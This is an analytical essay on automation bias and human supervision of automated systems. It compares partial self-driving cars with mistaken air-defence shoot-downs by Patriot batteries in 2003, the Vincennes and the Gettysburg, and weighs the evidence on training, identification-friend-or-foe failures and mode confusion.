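Without such data, it is hard to judge how safe BlueCruise is from Ford's latest figures. Drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with the system, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. According to the NTSB, the Level 2 crashes that Ford had reported by the end of 2025 included three fatal ones: those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and one involving an F-150 pickup. But nobody knows how many crashes Ford has not heard about, and nearly all of the hands-free miles were on motorways, which are safer than other roads.

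Ford plans to automate more of each journey. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that the company's second-generation system, due in 2027 on an electric pickup called the Fathom, will drive from one motorway slip road to another while the driver watches. This gives some reason for concern, because research cited by the NTSB found that drivers spent considerably more time on other activities with one carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its older one.

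## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

American Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Unlike many of the drivers in the Tesla and Ford crashes, who were not paying attention and did nothing until it was too late, the crews were watching their screens and acted quickly. The shoot-downs concern a different part of the supervisor's job, which is to doubt a machine that wrongly identifies a threat.

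### How a battery finds and fires at a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a cabin on the back of a truck. Three soldiers work in the cabin, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). The tactical control officer decides what each target is and whether to fire. The tactical control assistant helps to identify targets and fires the missile. The third soldier runs the communications. A battalion command post, under an officer called the tactical director, coordinates several batteries.

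The radar tracks objects in the sky, and the computer works out their height, speed and path. It uses these to classify each object as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile, and shows the result as a symbol on the screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew mostly sees the computer's conclusions, but can call up the data behind a symbol, including the object's speed, if there is time.

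Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of slides from an MIT course, estimated that a Patriot engagement takes 50 to 100 seconds before launch, with about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for identification and 20 for preparing the missile. One type of Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, was in the air for only three or four minutes.

### A mode borrowed from nuclear defence

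An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave permission to begin, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. This made sense at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit and one missed warhead could destroy a city, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

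Hawley worked on early studies of Patriot, which supported the view that its automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, or unable to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the system entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use that mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to control each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, although, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that it had shot down no more than four of 47 Scuds. Hawley wrote a paper that year warning against the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but persuaded nobody.

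In 2003 the sky over Iraq was almost the opposite of what Safeguard's designers had expected. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If the computer had mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones. It would have classified 99.98% of sorties correctly, but nearly half of the missile symbols on the screen would have been wrong. Crews could easily have known from experience that the computer rarely misidentified aircraft without suspecting that so many of its missile symbols were false.

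### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

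The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and its symbol showed it coming straight at the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

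The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, which gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had found the encrypted signal, Mode 4, working before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 might not have helped if a power failure had disabled all the aircraft's IFF equipment.

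The battery also had poor information about other aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had known more about the wider airspace.

The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting equipment to soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. The longer figure might start when the track first appeared and the shorter one when the computer classified it as a missile, but neither source explains its starting point. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) puts the aircraft about 16 miles, or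 one minute's flying time, from the battery. That would mean a speed of about 960 mph, which is implausible for an aircraft returning to land, so the distance, the time or both must be rough.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the radar and possibly killed the crew while they waited. The Times reported that Iraq fired no such missiles during the war, but the crew could not have known that on the third day.

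The MIT physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane" because Iraq's air force was grounded. That would have been a good rule for anything the computer classified as an aircraft, but it would not have protected the Tornado, which the crew believed was a missile.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, AP reported. The Air Force said the pilot had not known that the radar was American. Another pilot said, "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us," according to Trench Art's account of the clash. The Tornado's crew had died because a Patriot crew believed an anti-radiation missile was attacking them. In these accounts,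 the only such attack on a Patriot came from this American F-16.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, some units put their launchers on standby. Their systems stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone readied a launcher. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites a finding by US Central Command, which ran the war, that these reports made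 all three crews "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

The three Patriot crews' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. They used the same software and exchanged tracks, so they did not judge independently and could all repeat a single mistake.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who had been embedded with the battalion, uses unnamed sources to describe what happened next. The screen at the second battery, Echo, showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact at Echo's position. With seconds left, an officer at the command post ordered Echo to ready its launchers. Two missiles launched before anyone had checked the track's speed. They hit one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30.

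It is unclear what the computer had detected. Central Command said that the crews mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and that nothing was at that point in the sky. The missiles were PAC-3s, a newer type that uses its own seeker to search for its target as it approaches. By Hawley's account, they found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Postol similarly suggested that radars close together had picked up one another's signals, and that the missiles had changed course sharply to reach aircraft they had not been aimed at.

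The second F/A-18's symbol then changed to a missile on the screen of another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles further south. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot survived. The next day Echo's screen showed 15 missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command post and was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The sources believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

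### Whether a person or the machine fired

Sources describe Patriot's mode differently, partly because they use similar words for different things. The Ministry of Defence called the battery that hit the Tornado "autonomous", meaning it was operating without a proper link to its battalion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported this as "autonomous mode", which readers could easily mistake for automatic fire.

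| Source | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | The crew decided to launch | Outside its inquiry |
| US Central Command | The crew fired in perceived self-defence | The command post ordered two missiles launched |
| Defense Science Board | "Largely automatic" operation in general | The same |
| Hawley, for the Army Research Laboratory and later | The crew acted on a false classification | The battery fired automatically when its launchers became ready |
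| Bertuccelli | Believed to be automatic | Believed to be automatic |

The best evidence indicates that a person fired the missile at the Tornado. The British inquiry had access to American witness statements, and described both the Patriot crew's decision to fire and what would have happened had they delayed. Central Command also found that the crew fired, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board's phrase describes how Patriot units generally operated and does not establish who fired this missile. Bertuccelli's slides give no evidence for their statement about the mode, and they appeared the day before the British findings.

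A person was therefore in the loop when the Patriot shot down the Tornado and killed its crew. This looks like automation bias, since the soldiers accepted the computer's classification and had little other evidence to check it against. The error was not a failure to veto an automatic shot in time.

The F/A-18 shoot-down is harder to classify. According to Hawley, the tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the battery should prepare to fire. But Echo was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only having its launchers on standby kept it from firing, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The director either did not know what mode the battery was in or forgot what the order would do in that mode.

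This is a clear case of mode confusion. In semi-automatic mode the same order would have left the decision to fire with a person. The danger came from the combination of two settings, and the officer giving the order was not with the crew whose system would carry it out. Some Tesla drivers made a similar mistake when they cancelled the automatic steering without realising that the cruise control was still on.

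Central Command said that the command post ordered the launch, but this may describe only the effect of the order. Hawley's account is more convincing because his team read the Army's inquiry documents, and Riggs's sources independently described an order to ready the launchers followed by an automatic launch. A person's order triggered the shot, probably before anyone had decided to fire.

It is less certain that the confusion caused White's death. The director believed that a missile was seconds from hitting Echo, and might have ordered a shot anyway. Alpha's officers showed that a second look could work, but they were further back and had more time.

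### Two engagements in eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley gives this as a fratricide rate of 18%, and that figure led the Army to ask for his study. The result is appalling, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, and the data are consistent with anything between about 2% and 52%. The two mistakes were also hardly independent, since they happened within 11 days, in the same war and with some of the same faults.

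More importantly, the 18% covers only engagements in which a person or the machine fired, so it doesn't measure the share of the computer's errors that crews failed to catch. Riggs mentions hundreds of false missile tracks, and saw one near miss himself before the invasion, when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" Adding that case to Alpha's and to Echo's 15 tracks gives 17 false missiles at which crews held fire, compared with two at which batteries fired, which would be a catch rate of 89%.

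The 89% is not a proper estimate either. It comes from one reporter's observations and sources. Fifteen of the cases appeared on one screen at the same time, and most of the cases came after soldiers had learned to distrust the system. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can reconstruct the full number. But crews clearly caught some of the machine's errors, and even a high catch rate could have been too low, because the machine made so many.

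### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley's study grew out of Major General Vane's question about how to keep operators vigilant, and became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. The name is misleading, because neither shoot-down resembles the vigilance decrement found in laboratories. The crews noticed the symbols promptly, but they had no reason to doubt them and were not in the habit of doing so.

Hawley traced this to what he called "undisciplined automation". Engineers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the crew, but nobody worked out exactly what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. The Army did not fully fix the problem or cover it in operators' training. It assumed crews would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could.

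The Army encouraged crews to trust the Patriot system without question. The British inquiry independently found that the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot. A unit in Jordan had seen the system report false missiles before the invasion, but the Army did not warn the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal briefing quoted by Riggs.

Training was another problem. Soldiers practised fixed drills, and the Army judged them ready if they completed the steps correctly. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of" crews with such limited training. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track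 aircraft "have atrophied". Bainbridge described the same loss of unused skills in industrial plants. After the Gulf War the Army had also cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews.

Even a skilled crew would have had trouble influencing the automatic mode. Hawley complains that it was mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which an operator could change how the computer handled a target. Patriot operators had far fewer options between letting the system fire and stopping it than drivers have in a partly automated car, where they can nudge the steering or slow down slightly while leaving the automation on.

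Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for this combination of unreliable automation and unprepared operators. He argues that such a system is in practice fully automated when its crew is inadequately trained. The Tornado shoot-down is a good example, since the Patriot crew's approval added almost no independent check.

In Hawley's experience, officials often considered the requirement for "positive human control" met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) set a higher standard in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. Operators must decide whether to fire or hold fire by consciously reasoning about the target, not by simply going along with the machine.

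His diagnosis deserves weight because he set out much of it in 1992, before the accidents. But he may be inclined to favour it, since human performance is his field and his team later worked on the remedies. The evidence is also mixed on whether better-trained crews would have avoided these deaths. An expert might have noticed that the Tornado was flying too slowly for a missile, but would still have had no IFF reply, poor communications and little time.

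### Faulty classification and missing signals

Other investigators emphasised the equipment more. The Ministry of Defence listed the crew's training as only one of several contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, rules of engagement, missing codes, an IFF failure and aircraft routes planned without regard to Patriot positions. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot.

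The Defense Science Board also began with IFF. It found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it often had in exercises. Second, it found that weak links between Patriot, the Air Force's radar planes and the Navy's ships left a battery "very much alone". Third, it criticised Patriot's automatic operation and recommended giving operators more control. The board estimated that 60 batteries watching 41,000 flights had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

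Postol blamed radar interference and the missile's homing, while Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, blamed the software. Raytheon, which had an obvious interest in the answer, pointed out that problems with identification and situational awareness extended well beyond Patriot. The Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* paper (2003) mentioned both training and poor connections between systems.

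These explanations are mostly compatible with Hawley's. Interference, bad software and broken IFF made dangerous errors more frequent, while blind trust and poor training made crews less likely to catch them. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, likewise looked for causes in the interactions between the aircraft, the battery and the organisations above them, rather than blaming a single failure.

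The disagreement matters more for deciding what to fix. A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado whatever the crew believed, just as Volvo's automatic braking would probably have helped in Tempe whatever the operator was watching. But if the track fired on in the 2 April shoot-down was false, there was no aircraft there to reply, and White's IFF may have made no difference. Preventing that shoot-down would then have required cleaner radar data or a crew able to recognise a false track.

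### The recommended reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the board found that there had been enough evidence to do so. The official inquiry also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its published summary did not describe the violations, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

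Hawley thought the reprimand was unjustified and called the board's reasoning hindsight. The crews had done what the Army had trained and encouraged them to do. He also doubted that they knew, while their interceptors were in flight, that they had fired at anything other than a ballistic missile. His objection is persuasive, because to abort the shot the director would have had to change his mind within seconds about an apparent missile that three crews had confirmed and that seemed about to kill his own soldiers.

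Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. The Uber operator in Tempe was taken to court, although her employer had also designed a job that people do badly. However, she was probably watching television, while the Patriot crews were trying to do their job.

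### Remedies and their costs

The first remedy, putting launchers on standby, played a part in the second accident. Standby was meant to keep launchers from firing, but taking them off it looked like an ordinary step in preparing to fire. The Army later replaced it with a feature called Weapon Safe, which *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes as requiring an operator to approve each engagement. This design is better because readying a launcher no longer amounts to permission to fire. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew approved that shot.

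After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. This could prevent nearly all mistaken shots, but it could also cause the batteries to miss real missiles. By Bertuccelli's figures, a crew facing an Al Samoud missile would have between 80 and 190 seconds left after completing its own steps, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach its target. Hawley thought the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

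Britain changed the aircraft. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every crew exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. These measures are inexpensive, and with them Main and Williams would have known that allied batteries could not identify their aircraft as friendly.

The US Army also tested a larger Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, so that the decision to fire would not be left to two people in a cabin. More people there could see more information before anyone fired, but they might not agree quickly enough to stop a missile. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the courses much, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley's team successfully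 demonstrated more demanding training. Units got some of the equipment, but the Army largely ignored the new teaching method.

Hawley reported that fratricides and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no rates, and testers create difficult situations on purpose, so these results cannot show how often crews would make such mistakes in war. They are still good evidence that the remedies had not removed the problem.

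The missile-defence lobby group MDAA was more optimistic, saying in *One Year Ago* (2021) that the lessons had prevented any similar incident in the Middle East. Better training may have helped, but the rule that stopped batteries from firing without permission may have helped too.

Soldiers seem to worry less about automation bias than about other problems. Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 soldiers to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of the system first and automation bias seventh. The Army's technical specialists appeared more concerned about automation bias than other soldiers did, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison. Perhaps the training had worked, or perhaps the people most likely to trust the machine too much were the least likely to see that as a danger.

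### The case for automatic fire

Hawley still wants to keep the automatic mode. If an enemy launched many ballistic missiles at once, people could not approve each shot fast enough. Operators who trusted the system too little and kept interrupting it would let missiles through. He wants crews to learn from experience which situations the computer handles reliably, and to give it more freedom in those.

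The base rates support him. In a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, almost every missile symbol would be real, and hesitation would cause more deaths than it prevented. In Iraq, where there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, trusting those symbols was dangerous. A commander could in principle switch modes as the threat changed.

That becomes much harder if aircraft and missiles arrive together, which the Defense Science Board expected in future wars. The compromise of allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles depends on the computer identifying them correctly. According to Hawley, Echo was already in that mode when it fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist and killed Nathan White.

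## Other mistaken air-defence shoot-downs, 1988 to 2026

Requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado. Two US Navy cases are a better test of this remedy, because in both a ship's captain decided to fire and investigators later examined what he had been told. Both ships used Aegis, an automated system that tracks objects around a ship and controls its missiles.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

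On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, authorised the missile launch, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's recordings showed that its system had tracked the airliner more or less correctly, as an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and answering IFF queries with a civilian code. But sailors in the control room told the captain that the airliner was descending towards the ship.

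The mistake seems to have begun when an operator briefly picked up a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment set to the distance of the airport after the airliner moved on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Once his colleagues believed that an F-14 was approaching, they misread or misreported later information to fit that belief. Fogarty thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

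They also had reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had moved three to Bandar Abbas, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The Americans had no intelligence that Iran had adapted these fighters to attack ships, but considered it possible. Fourteen months earlier, another American warship, USS Stark, had not defended itself when an Iraqi jet hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

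Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is far longer than a driver gets, but he was also directing a gun battle. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, concluded that the same aircraft was not a threat, though his ship was not under fire.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a news conference that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Rogers was in the loop, but he was applying a rule with the same default as Patriot's automatic mode, which was to fire unless information arrived that cleared the aircraft.

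A leaked account reported in *No Navy comment on Vincennes report* (The Press, 1988) attributed the disaster to human errors, not to any major malfunction of Aegis. That is accurate but slightly understates the designers' responsibility. The captain's large screens did not show an aircraft's altitude, so someone had to read it off a smaller display, compare it with earlier readings and announce whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show this information on the large screens. The officer who passed the information to Rogers was faulted for not checking it adequately, but the Secretary of Defense ordered that an administrative censure arising from the case be withdrawn.

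### USS Gettysburg and the Navy's own jets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ships had been under attack from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

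Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the Gettysburg's crew had badly degraded data. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports repeated failures of the ship's IFF and of Link 16, the data network American ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew, who believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, identified them as Houthi anti-ship missiles.

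The watch in the control room had changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). A missing reply is much weaker evidence of a missile when the IFF is faulty. Suppose there are nine friendly jets in the air for every enemy missile, and missiles never give a friendly reply. If the IFF fails to register 1% of friendly replies, an object that seems silent has a 92% chance of being a missile. If it fails to register 30%, the chance is only 27%. An operator who thinks the IFF is working will therefore be confident that a silent object is a missile when it is probably a friendly jet.

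The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. The investigators judged the decision wrong given all the information available to him, and found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised sailors up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This was automation bias much like that in the Tornado case. The Navy heavily redacted the investigation, and published accounts of it do not include how long Hodges had to decide. Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds, according to the Associated Press' *2 US Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea* (2024).

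Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. He wrote that one operator received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier announced over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the official findings, though the investigation later confirmed the IFF faults and the gap in radar coverage. If he is right, several people knew enough to prevent the shot, but the captain heard none of them.

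Eyer also describes a safeguard that should have stopped the captain. Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before firing and blocks the missile if it gets a friendly reply. An independent check would have needed a different signal, but this one relied on the same equipment that had misled the crew, so one fault could both mislead the crew and defeat the check.

The cruiser's captain also had human supervisors. The carrier group operated by what the Navy calls "command by negation", in which the captain acts on his own judgement unless the admiral or the admiral's staff overrule him. In the terms used for weapons, the staff were "on the loop", supervising a captain instead of a machine. Like many supervisors of machines, they were slow to intervene. The group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile had been, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us",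 but the officer in charge of the watch did not give an order to hold fire for almost five minutes. The second missile followed the first by about a minute, so even a quick veto might have come too late to stop it.

The Navy replaced Hodges about a month later. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors who challenge a mistaken decision. The training criticism is well founded, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group it was defending. Oddly, the summary leaves out the equipment. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident and that the IFF problem affected other ships too, so replacing one captain would not have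 fixed it.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 am on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, which was under attack from Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake, but it did not name a weapon.

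The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and shot down all three aircraft. TWZ (2026) could not confirm the report but found it plausible, and sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Some commentators assumed that the weapon was Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) claimed a general consensus for this on 5 March, after the Journal's report, and treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons.

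The physical evidence fits an attack by a fighter better than one by a ground-launched missile. Video showed one F-15E falling without its tail fins, and a former fighter pilot thought the survival of all six people pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. A large ground-launched missile would more often kill the crew. Central Command's wording fits either theory, because fighters are part of a country's air defences.

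The investigation does not appear to have produced a public result by early December. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* ("Three US F-15Es were destroyed by friendly fire"), wrote in September that the reasons for the misidentification were still not fully clear. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but does not explain why it happened. Nobody has said publicly what the attacker's instruments showed, whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, who authorised the shots or how long that person had to decide.

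The case is therefore not evidence of an automation failure. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, it was more likely a human failure, and a puzzling one. The former pilot said that air-defence pilots should first query an aircraft's IFF and, if they get no friendly answer, go and look at it. Even an aircraft with its IFF switched off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent.

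First accounts of such incidents are often unreliable. On the day the Vincennes fired, before any investigation, President Reagan called the shoot-down "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library (1988)). Central Command at first said that the jet the Gettysburg hit had just taken off from the carrier, but it was coming back to land.

Two losses of F-16s are even less useful as evidence. Ukraine lost one, with its pilot, during a Russian missile attack in August 2024, and investigated friendly fire as a possible cause. Because the cause has not been established, the loss cannot be counted as a mistaken shoot-down, let alone as a failure of a particular weapon. The other F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes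 the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon has adopted "incorrect targeting" as its new term for friendly fire. The pilot survived, and the investigation is still open.

### Why these cases cannot rank people against machines

Mistaken shoot-downs also happen when people make the firing decision themselves. The Vincennes alone killed almost a hundred times as many people as the two fatal Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 combined. Keeping a person in the loop guarantees that somebody decides, but that person can still decide wrongly if they rely on a wrong label or a colleague's wrong report.

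Many of the causes had little to do with whether a person or the machine controlled the firing. Faulty IFF contributed to the loss of the Tornado and the aircraft shot down by the Gettysburg, and a misattributed IFF code misled the crew of the Vincennes. The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado had poor communications, and the Gettysburg's crew had barely worked with the aircraft they were meant to protect. Better identification and coordination would make both kinds of control safer, so improving them would probably be more useful than debating which mode to use.

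Fear of the opposite mistake, failing to fire at a real threat, also recurs in these cases. The Stark's failure to defend itself preceded the Vincennes disaster. The day before the F-15Es were shot down, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, and a US Army investigation found that it had evaded the defences, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). The drone attack may have made the Kuwaitis quicker to fire, but that is only a guess. A fair comparison of ways to control a weapon must also count the people who die because it did not shoot, and a list of mistaken shoot-downs leaves them out.

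Such a list also doesn't show error rates. Suppose crews approved 1,000 shots by hand, five of them mistaken, while batteries on automatic fired 50, one of them mistaken. The list would contain five human errors and one automatic error, even though the automatic error rate was four times as high. Even those rates could mislead, because commanders tend to choose automatic fire when many fast missiles are coming and people have the least time to think.

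The two Patriot mistakes in 11 engagements cannot be compared directly with the Navy's record in the Red Sea, where the Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times and the Gettysburg's was the one widely reported shoot-down of a friendly jet. The Patriot total counts shots by the defenders, while the Red Sea total counts attacks by the enemy. To compare them properly, we would need to know, for similar threats, how often each arrangement mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, how often somebody stopped the shot in time, and how many real missiles got through during the checks.

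## What large groups of drivers and cars show

The counts missing for air defence are easier to get for cars. Drivers cover billions of miles, police and insurers record many of their crashes, and researchers can film journeys on which nothing goes wrong.

### What drivers do while the car steers

Gaspar and Carney, in *The effect of partial automation on driver attention*, filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy motorway and were told to use Autopilot. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time looking at the road ahead and 13% looking at the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances away from the road were longer, and so were their longest spells of repeatedly looking away. An average can hide this, because a driver who watches the road almost constantly but once looks down for six seconds may have a better average than one who keeps checking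 the speedometer, despite being in much more danger.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) lists four studies, including this one and one by Morando and colleagues (2021), in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer.

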